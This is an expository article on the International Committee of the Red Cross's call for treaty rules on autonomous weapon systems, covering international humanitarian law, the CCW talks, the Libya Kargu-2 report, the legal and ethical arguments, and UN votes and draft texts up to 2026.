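# The International Committee of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons and military AI

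## The ICRC and its May 2021 call for new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that assists victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Since May 2021 the ICRC has asked states for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapon systems and restrict the rest. Once a person has activated these weapons, they select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC has also made recommendations on military AI software that advises commanders but leaves the decision to a person.

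### The ICRC's mandate

The ICRC was founded in 1863. Under its *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, it is an association governed by the Swiss Civil Code, with 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens. It also has international legal personality and a status equivalent to that of an international organisation, so that it can carry out its mandate from states. States gave it this mandate in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the protocols they later added, and the 1986 Statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The ICRC regards the mandate as distinguishing it from both UN agencies and non-governmental organisations.

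Much of the ICRC's mandate is practical. In wars between states, for instance, it has a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. But the Movement's statutes also charge it with spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing "any development thereof". According to the ICRC (2017), it consults governments and drafts a text, which a diplomatic conference debates and changes before states adopt it. The Geneva Conventions began as ICRC drafts. The ICRC cannot make law itself, and governments are free to ignore its proposals.

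Governments still tend to listen to the ICRC. It takes no side in a conflict and usually raises violations with the parties in confidence, which helps its staff keep their access to prisons and front lines. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, told Defense One, in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, that the ICRC's stance had greatly affected the earlier processes on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, both of which ended in bans. The ICRC also rarely asks for treaties. Neil Davison, its senior scientific and policy adviser, writes in its *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that it "does not recommend creating new rules lightly".

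### The rules on attacks and the forum in Geneva

Three rules of IHL govern every attack, and the argument over autonomous weapons depends on them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper from October 2025, revised in March 2026, explains them in detail.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and combatants gain it when they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars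 are military objectives by nature, while a hotel is one only during military use, such as housing troops.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must weigh the two beforehand, based on what is reasonably foreseeable. Precautions are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. These include doing everything feasible to verify the target, and cancelling or suspending the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective, as Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021).

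States discuss how these rules bear on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They adopted it in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The convention itself contains only general provisions, and the bans and restrictions are in protocols annexed to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, these protocols cover mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, weapons that injure through very small fragments, and munitions left unexploded after a war. States can add a protocol at any time, and Davison writes that a new one could contain rules on autonomous weapons. Talks on the subject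 began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal working group, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

This forum works by consensus, which lets a single country block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) points out. A country can also obstruct a meeting before any proposal is discussed. In November 2024 Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the participation of observers, so the parties met informally instead, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The consensus rule has a weaker legal basis than the practice suggests. According to *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a policy brief from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the rules of procedure specify no voting mode, and the UN Office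 of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the background paper to its 2021 position, the ICRC (2021) calls a weapon autonomous if no person chooses the specific target. It says such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by an object or person".

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition dating from the 1980s, is a convenient example. It is something between a missile and a small aircraft, and Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an entry in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints a description of it by the journalist James Vincent. A ground crew activates the Harpy by launching it into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. It has to be able to wait because enemy troops often switch off their radars to avoid detection. When its sensor picks up radar emissions,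 software compares them with a target profile, the general pattern that triggers a strike. For the Harpy, this is the kind of signal an air-defence radar emits. If the two match, the Harpy dives onto the source. The crew knows what type of target it will hit, but not which radar, or exactly when or where.

Other weapons use different sensors and profiles, based on heat, shape, weight, sound, speed or direction of travel. The definition depends on who or what selects the target. A weapon is not autonomous in this sense just because it can navigate by itself, or because it can lock on to a target that a person has already picked. The definition also doesn't require AI. The ICRC notes in its 2026 list of frequently asked questions that air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons while running on simple, rule-based software.

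This broad definition covers a lot of old equipment. Mines fit it because their victims set them off, and the ICRC accepts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definition also covers close-in guns that defend warships against missiles, such as the American Phalanx, when they run in automatic mode, as well as active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at tanks, sensor-fused munitions, and some loitering munitions. Not everyone finds this breadth helpful. Jack McDonald of King's College London told Vincent that some people call loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons and others just call them loitering munitions, because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades.

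Except for mines, armed forces tightly restrict how they use autonomous weapons. They use them mostly against projectiles, aircraft, radars, ships and tanks. Most operate in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many are fixed in place. Armed forces use most of them where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones. In almost all cases, an operator watches in real time and can override the weapon or shut it off.

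The ICRC worries that these habits are voluntary and under pressure. Remote-controlled sentry guns at certain borders already identify human targets on their own, though an operator must still authorise the shot. Removing the operator would require only a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine. In January 2021 General John Murray, the head of US Army Futures Command, said he doubted that any human could keep up with a drone swarm, Defense One reported.

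### Autonomous weapons in use, and the Libya report

Two statements from 2026 about whether autonomous weapons are already in use seem at first to conflict. The ICRC wrote in its March paper that their use in armed conflict "is already a reality". On 25 August the Associated Press reported on a joint appeal by the ICRC and the UN in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), and noted that neither organisation had confirmed battlefield use of what people often call killer robots.

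The ICRC and the joint appeal are counting different things. The ICRC includes every weapon that fits its definition, even landmines. "Killer robot" suggests a machine that hunts people, and the joint appeal treated that as a line nobody had yet crossed, though the world was "dangerously close" to it. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* likewise states that the campaign knows of no verified use of weapons that choose a target, and the time and place of an attack, from sensor data without human approval. Read literally, that wording would cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, so the campaign presumably means newer and less confined systems. In 2021 the ICRC itself knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except anti-personnel mines, and in 2026 it still described autonomous weapons as being used against objects.

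The best-known possible counterexample comes from Libya. In a report of 8 March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how Turkish-backed forces of the Government of National Accord had driven back Khalifa Haftar's forces the year before. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge to its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

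The panel reported that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, listed its transfer among Turkey's breaches of the arms embargo, and said the weapon was set up to attack without a data link. It did not report that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed a person on its own. Because of the word "or", the passage does not establish which weapons struck whom, and it identifies no single autonomous strike. Vincent took a remark about "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text it directly follows a mention of the Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to describe losses of those systems.

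Specialists drew different conclusions from the same few lines. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine-learning targeting played a part. McDonald accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was", and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also being used. Nasu thought the argument over a first robot killing was misguided. He thought it mattered more whether the drones could comply with the law and whether their users employed them lawfully, and the panel did not address lawful use. Further evidence may be hard to find because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or its software is in control.

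### From questions to a position, 2011 to 2020

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and for some years it mostly asked questions. In March 2014 it convened an international meeting of experts on the technical, military, legal and humanitarian issues. In its *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* from the same period, it asked how such a weapon could tell a combatant from a civilian, whether it could call off a disproportionate attack, and who would be held responsible for a violation. At that stage it only wanted states to properly assess the human cost and the legal implications.

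In 2015 the ICRC went further and called for internationally agreed limits. A second expert meeting followed in March 2016, on autonomy in the "critical functions" of weapons, meaning the selection and attack of targets. This usefully narrowed the subject from how clever a machine is to whether it performs those two steps. The ICRC wrote in its report of the meeting that government experts by then broadly agreed that humans must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but were much less clear about what type of control, or how much.

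The ICRC tried to supply the missing content in two later publications. Its ethics report of April 2018 suggested that moral concerns might rule out weapons aimed at people. In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a joint study that broke human control down into practical measures. Some apply to the weapon, such as limits on its targets and tasks and a means of deactivating it. Others apply to the environment, such as keeping civilians away, or to how operators supervise the system. Verdict, a technology news site, summarised the study's proposal as a combination of all three kinds of measures.

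By the summer of 2020 the ICRC had a fairly settled list of limits, but it had not said whether they should take the form of a treaty, policy standards or an exchange of good practice.

### The position of 12 May 2021

Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, settled the matter in a speech to diplomats on 12 May 2021. The written position that the ICRC issued that day recommends new, legally binding rules in three parts:

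1. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use is such that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The main ground is that such weapons are indiscriminate.
2. A ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and combatants *hors de combat*.
3. Regulation of the design and use of all other autonomous weapons, through a combination of four kinds of limit.

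The four kinds of limit are these:

- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature;
- limits on how long, over how wide an area and on what scale a weapon may operate, partly so that people can judge and control the specific attack;
- limits on the situations of use, such as allowing only those where civilians and civilian objects are not present;
- requirements for human–machine interaction, notably effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

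Both bans cover weapons "designed or used" in the forbidden way, so a munition built to attack vehicles would fall under the second ban if its user turned it on people. Using it against a crewed tank would not, because the ICRC specified force against persons "directly as opposed to against objects" when it restated its position to the GGE in August 2021, in a statement that Rešlová reprints. The phrase "such as" left states some discretion over targets and situations. The ICRC narrowed that discretion in its March 2026 paper, where it asks for limits on situations of use, "namely" to those without civilians, and adds that weapons should destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

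The ICRC's position would not outlaw autonomous weapons as a class. Ships could still use the Phalanx, and the ICRC maintained that its proposals were in line with what armed forces already did. It also welcomed softer measures alongside a treaty, such as a political declaration, technical standards for testing, and national moratoria.

The demand for binding law and the two explicit bans were therefore new, while the limits in the third part largely repeated what the ICRC had proposed the year before. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, nonetheless thought the proposal's structure as important as the demand for binding law. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, it welcomed the pairing of bans with regulation and saw a similar pattern in a recent opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee. It hoped that people who had talked past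 each other for years might agree on that approach. It also cited the Libya report as a clear indication that weapons in urgent need of regulation were coming into use, though the panel's wording does not support so firm a reading.

Sauer called the announcement "potentially game-changing". A month later, Nasu, who did not mention the ICRC, was sceptical of any treaty-making in this field. He argued that the law already forbids weapons that cannot comply with it, and that a weapons treaty works only where states share a political interest and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its military benefit.

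Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected many states to take their cues from the ICRC. He described its approach as nuanced, drawing on both the advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the US government, which had pressed for compliance with existing law. He told Defense One that if the recommendations gained support, debate would shift to the meaning of terms, such as what makes an autonomous weapon "unpredictable" and what kind of human involvement is enough. The ICRC had left these questions open and offered to discuss with states exactly what the bans and limits would cover.

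## Why the ICRC wants some autonomous weapons banned and the rest restricted

The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 sets out the legal reasoning behind its demands. It starts from the premise, which the states in Geneva already accept, that IHL binds people and that a machine can neither obey nor break it. Whoever plans, orders or carries out an attack must therefore judge whether it is lawful and answer for that judgement.

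With most weapons, people make this judgement about a particular target. A pilot about to fire at a truck can consider what it is doing, who is near it and what the enemy would lose if it were destroyed. Users of an autonomous weapon, such as the Harpy's crew, have to make the judgement about a target that nobody has seen yet, and nobody has chosen the place or time of the strike.

### Judging every strike in advance

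Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing many of the rules on attacks, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon or when its sensors find a match. The ICRC argues for activation, because the weapon needs no human input after that point and any human assessment has to come before it. The ICRC also cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

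The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack. A weapon that destroys five unrelated vehicles carries out five attacks, and each must satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The user therefore has to ensure beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a week. It is feasible only if the user restricts the targets, area, duration and surroundings so tightly that few outcomes remain possible. This is how the ICRC derives its proposed limits from the existing rules.

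The United States and its allies start from the same rules but propose a looser test. Under draft articles that the United States described to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, a combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if they do so in good faith and consistent with due diligence. Whether relying on them is lawful depends on factors such as the weapon's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-sponsored the draft in 2023. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined them by 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

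The two tests are closer than they look, because the ICRC asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. But the ICRC wants users to prevent wrongful strikes by limiting where and how they use the weapon, while the American test gives commanders more room to accept a known error rate when the alternatives are worse or time is short.

### Unpredictable weapons

IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC applies this rule to any autonomous weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and writes that using one would be "tantamount to blind firing".

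The ICRC has three kinds of technology in mind. Many machine-learning models are opaque, meaning that engineers can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Some systems could also keep learning after activation. The user would then learn little from tests and legal reviews, because the weapon would have changed since it was reviewed. Swarms can produce behaviour that no single drone in them has, and the user could forecast it only as a range of probabilities. The ICRC says that such machine-learning systems would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature, which allows for exceptions.

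"Unpredictable" is a vague term. The ICRC conceded in its earlier work on ethics that no weapon is completely predictable, even one that people control directly, and it has never proposed a numerical threshold. But its position paper does list what a user needs to know: how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, what the weapon is likely to do in the actual conditions, and how darkness, weather, malfunction or enemy deception might change its behavior. Users of guided bombs already need similar knowledge, since a bomb that steers by GPS may miss if the enemy feeds it false signals. Military lawyers also work with terms as loose as "excessive" harm, so vagueness alone is a weak reason to reject the ban.

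The word "explained" causes more trouble because, read literally, it would ban any weapon that relied on a model whose outputs nobody can explain. Extensive testing might show that an image-recognition model performs very consistently, even though nobody can say why it classified a given image as it did. The United States objects to rules of this kind. It argues that the type of algorithm in a weapon, like the type of fuel in a rocket, makes no difference to the law, and that what matters is how people use the weapon. The ICRC would probably reply that after a wrongful strike, investigators need to know why the weapon hit that person or object. Negotiators would have to settle how much explanation this requires.

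### Weapons that target people

A person's legal status depends on conduct and intention, and it can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A sensor would register the same movements whether he is taking them to sell or to help the enemy. The law still protects him from attack in the first case, but in the second he is participating directly in hostilities and loses that protection.

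Surrender is no easier to put into a target profile, partly because there is no single agreed way to do it. Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States regard a white flag as a request to negotiate, while Belgium, Cameroon and France regard it as surrender. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow on this problem. It adds that soldiers must not attack wounded soldiers, whether they lie still, gesture incoherently or stagger towards the enemy for help.

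Using such weapons on a large scale might also violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm that could not detect surrender or injury would be likely to strike many people who were already *hors de combat*. Hitoshi Nasu, who has doubts about a new treaty, also thinks that deploying weapons that cannot identify and spare such people would breach this rule.

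Exempting battlefields without civilians from the ban would still leave wounded and surrendering fighters at risk, since they are found wherever there is fighting. The absence of civilians removes only the danger of mistaking them for fighters.

The ICRC concluded from this in 2021 that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It repeated the phrase in 2025. A significant risk of violations does not make every such use illegal. A gun that fired for two minutes at troops charging across an otherwise empty, fenced strip, with an operator watching and ready to stop it, might break no rule. The case for a complete ban is that armed forces would not confine the weapon to such situations once they had it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*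 (2026) adds that these weapons could spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces. Under human rights law, police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and matching someone to a target profile could hardly establish that those conditions are met.

### Tanks, borrowed trucks and passing traffic

Objects are easier, provided they are military by nature. A tank continues to contribute to the enemy's military action from day to day, and it is recognizable as a tank. The ICRC notes that a weapon set to respond to the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one set to respond to utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

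Even a correct identification can go out of date. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops but stops being one when it returns to its normal route, which may happen between the weapon's activation and its strike. Other objects become targets because of how the enemy intends to use them, which no sensor can measure. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. It claims only that this lowers the risk, because destroying even a tank must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

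How long a weapon is active and how large an area it covers matter because rare errors add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 falsely matches the target profile. If *n* civilian vehicles pass, the chance of at least one wrongful trigger is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With the same sensor and software, this is about 2% for 20 vehicles and about 86% for 2,000. On a road with 20 civilian vehicles an hour, 2,000 would pass if the user left the weapon active for 100 hours, or covered ten such roads for ten hours.

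The calculation treats each vehicle as an independent trial, but real errors often cluster. If one model of bus resembles an armoured carrier, every bus of that model may trigger a strike. The calculation still shows why the ICRC is not satisfied with an accuracy figure from a test range. The ICRC reasons that activating a weapon when civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes is an indiscriminate attack, and at 86% it would be hard to argue that the user did not expect such a strike. A cap on the number of strikes would mainly limit the damage after an error.

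A strike can also be unlawful when the weapon has matched its target correctly. A real tank may be parked beside a clinic, and the user cannot weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing where the strike will happen. Attackers can sometimes assess the advantage across several strikes, for instance when loitering munitions destroy radars as part of one raid on an air-defence system, but unrelated strikes must each be proportionate on their own. The ICRC proposes allowing autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

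The ICRC agrees that autonomous weapons can be lawful in places without civilians. Its examples are the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, and land that a force can effectively and legitimately close to civilians. A difficulty for the ICRC is that its rule is stricter than proportionality, which tolerates some civilian harm. Under the ICRC's rule, a commander who could lawfully bomb a tank in a village could not send an autonomous weapon after it.

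The demand for supervision comes from the duty to cancel unlawful attacks, since someone must be watching with enough time to intervene. The ICRC says that choosing a very fast weapon doesn't excuse its user from this duty. If another available weapon would let a person stop the strike or warn civilians, the law may require that weapon instead.

Supervision conflicts with one of the main military attractions of autonomy. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reports that countries opposed to a pre-emptive ban value autonomous weapons because they could operate where communications are poor or the enemy blocks them. The ICRC allows for this by asking for supervision to the maximum extent feasible and, where it is not feasible, for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. The United States points out that an operator can control a weapon without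 exercising judgement, for example by reflexively approving every strike the weapon recommends. This is a fair warning about supervision, but it hardly shows that having no supervision would be better.

### Whether machines would spare more civilians

The vehicle calculation leaves out how people would perform. If soldiers at a checkpoint mistook 1 civilian vehicle in 500 for a threat, the imagined machine would make half as many mistakes. Supporters of autonomous weapons rely heavily on this kind of comparison. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such weapons might respect the law and ethical values better than soldiers do. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the GGE, lists potential benefits. In 2024 American officials warned that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and favour "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more.

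In its 2021 background paper, the ICRC replied that the comparison should be between people using weapons against targets they have chosen and people using weapons against whatever matches a target profile. It argued against comparing humans with machines because humans use both kinds of weapon. It maintained that using a profile always makes the law harder to apply, and that autonomous weapons reduce precision because their users know less about the eventual target.

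The ICRC is right about the comparison but less convincing about the result, for which it gives reasons and no data. A missile-defence gun in automatic mode hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, as the United States says, and its targets are rarely ambiguous. The ICRC's argument is much stronger for a weapon hunting trucks near a town, since a precise strike on the wrong truck still harms the people inside. Supporters of autonomous weapons also lack data. The ICRC observed in 2018 that claims of reduced risk to civilians were still contentious for lack of evidence.

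Many of the promised benefits also don't depend on letting a weapon select its targets. A US statement to the GGE, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), proposed five ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians. Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves, commanders could know more about nearby civilians, planners could better predict the effects of an operation, and forces could have less need to fire immediately in self-defence. Only the remaining proposal, automating the identification, selection and engagement of targets, clearly requires an autonomous weapon as the ICRC defines it. The ICRC's rules would still let armed forces pursue the other four.

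### The ethical argument

The ICRC's ethical case against targeting people is meant to hold even if better sensors one day weaken the legal case. The ICRC developed it with independent experts at a meeting in August 2017 and published the results in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The central idea is human agency, which means that a person should decide to use force and that person's intention should connect closely to the particular attack. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon intends to destroy "armoured vehicles fitting this technical signature" within a set area and time. The ICRC doubts that this amounts to an intention to attack the vehicle that the weapon eventually hits.

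Two further concerns are dignity and moral responsibility. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that people targeted by such machines become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this view, how someone is killed matters even when the killing is lawful. Moral responsibility is a concern because, after a strike, engineers may be able to explain that the person matched the target profile, but there may be nobody who can say why that person should have died in those circumstances. A soldier can also choose not to fire at a lawful target out of mercy, as the political theorist Alexander Leveringhaus has stressed, but an autonomous weapon will fire once it finds a match.

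The Russian Federation sees the same human quality as a defect. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General listed an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" alongside errors and poor mental or physical condition as sources of harm that autonomous weapons could reduce. This argument has some merit, since soldiers kill out of hatred and panic as well as sparing people out of pity. The United States judges the ethics by results, arguing that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. It also argues that commanders and states remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, and that automatic logs could make investigations easier. The ICRC accepts that assigning legal responsibility solves part of the problem, but holds that being liable for a death is different from having had a reason for causing it.

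One difficulty for the dignity argument is that artillery has long killed soldiers whom the gunners never saw, and few people think that each of those soldiers received much individual consideration. The ICRC answers that the gunners at least chose a specific target or group of targets. Whether that difference can support a ban depends on how much the process of killing matters compared with the number of deaths. Polls suggest that many people care about the process. The ICRC cites a 2017 Ipsos survey of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them, though opposition was only 31% in India and 45% in the United States. The ICRC also warns against equating opinion polls with the public conscience.

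The ICRC's rules would allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank and kill its crew, but forbid it to fire at the same soldiers on foot. This makes some legal sense because a tank's status is stable and a soldier's is not, although a crew may also be trying to surrender. It is much harder to defend ethically, because the weapon kills the crew on the basis of a sensor match, just as it would kill an infantryman, and no one has considered them as individuals. The ICRC acknowledged in 2018 that its concerns might also limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people. It later called the concerns "most acute" when people are the direct target, which explains why it gives those cases priority but doesn't justify the deaths inside the tank. A ban that covered crewed vehicles would be more consistent, but it would also outlaw weapons that armed forces already have, and states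 would be far less likely to accept it.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ban on unpredictable weapons relies least on ethics, since it largely spells out the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. The ban on targeting people relies on ethics most, because the legal argument establishes a serious risk of violations but doesn't rule out cases in which the weapon might comply with the law. The limits on targets and surroundings fall in between. They are meant to prevent violations of existing law, but they would also forbid some attacks that the law now permits. In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC said explicitly that new rules should go beyond existing IHL where necessary.

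The law-review article *Autonomous Weapons: How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons* reports that most major military powers oppose new international regulation and consider IHL sufficient. Russia said in its submission that it saw no convincing reasons for immediate bans or for adapting IHL to these weapons. It also said that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience are not sufficient grounds for a ban by themselves. Those phrases come from the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people in cases no treaty covers. The ICRC considers the clause a link between ethics and law, but acknowledges a debate over whether it can make a weapon unlawful.

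The American position is more open. The United States wants states first to clarify how existing rules apply and then identify any gaps. Its draft articles would prohibit some weapons outright, such as those designed to target civilians. But it does not accept general thresholds for human involvement, a position its delegates repeated in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

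The ICRC's best answer is that governments which all endorse the existing law disagree about what it requires. Its own dispute with the United States over advance judgement is an example. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new weapons, but, as Russia emphasises, the protocol doesn't specify how to do so or require them to publish the results. A government can therefore approve a weapon on its own reading of the law without disclosing that reading to other states. A treaty would at least give states a common text. That text could overlap with Russia's position, since Russia's submission lists limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the possible means of control, though Russia insists that each state should choose among them for itself.

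Gerald Mako of Cambridge University used Russia's conduct in Ukraine to test its argument in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 there in 2025, a total 120% higher than the year before. Mako concluded that Russia's use of drones had undermined compliance with IHL. This is strong evidence against trusting Russia's assurances, but weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because people still made the final decisions to strike. Mako writes that some of those operators watched civilians in real time and attacked them deliberately. Human control makes lawful judgement possible but doesn't guarantee it, and a new treaty couldn't guarantee compliance by forces that intend to break the law either.

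## The appeals for a treaty by 2026 and what states agreed

For two years after its position of May 2021, the ICRC asked for a treaty without saying when states should finish it. Then, on 5 October 2023, its new president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked world leaders in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* to launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026".

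The date came from *A New Agenda for Peace*, a July 2023 policy brief on international security in which Guterres recommended that states conclude such an instrument by 2026. The CCW's next review conference was also due that year. These conferences take place about every five years and can give the convention's working groups new tasks. But the deadline was ambitious, since nine years of talks in Geneva had not produced a mandate to negotiate.

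The appeal had the same three parts as the 2021 position, but some of its wording went further. Guterres and Spoljaric called it unacceptably dangerous to let machine-learning algorithms control autonomous weapons, describing them as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This is a poor description of an image-recognition model that engineers train, test and then freeze, and the ICRC's later legal paper was more careful. Guterres and Spoljaric also wanted to prohibit machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". Read literally, that would include a weapon that destroys a crewed tank, which the 2021 position allows.

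They also argued that governments may be readier to go to war if autonomous weapons seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians. This argument fits the UN's role better than the ICRC's, because IHL regulates conduct in war regardless of who started it.

### Four votes in New York

The General Assembly took up the subject that same autumn, and its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since.

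| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly adopted the first three in December of each year, as resolutions 78/241, 79/62 and 80/57. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so Russia and the United States sent him submissions in 2024. The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, open to countries outside the CCW, and the 2025 resolution urged the GGE to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), the fourth, on 29 October 2026, urged the CCW's parties to start negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

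The vote totals hardly changed, but the United States went from voting for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 to voting against them in 2025 and 2026. The other votes against in 2026 came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

These totals overstate support for a treaty, though campaigners often cite them as evidence of it. Assembly resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate, and "an instrument" could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Three weeks after the 2026 vote, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*) that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time. That is still a large majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but well short of 163.

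### The draft text of August 2026

Meanwhile, the GGE had a mandate to "consider and formulate", by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By July 2026 its chair had put a set of elements into a draft report, and in August the ICRC compared them with its own demands.

The draft contained much of what the ICRC wanted. It prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". It required human judgement and control, with four measures for putting this into practice. It also required testing in realistic and variable environments, and called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC thought these provisions together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons into practical form, and urged states not to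 shorten them.

The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also omitted a rule, included in the chair's drafts of May and December 2025, that would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC had largely secured its first ban, the one closest to existing law, but not the two provisions that would most clearly have added to the law. The ICRC wrote that their absence would "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of the text.

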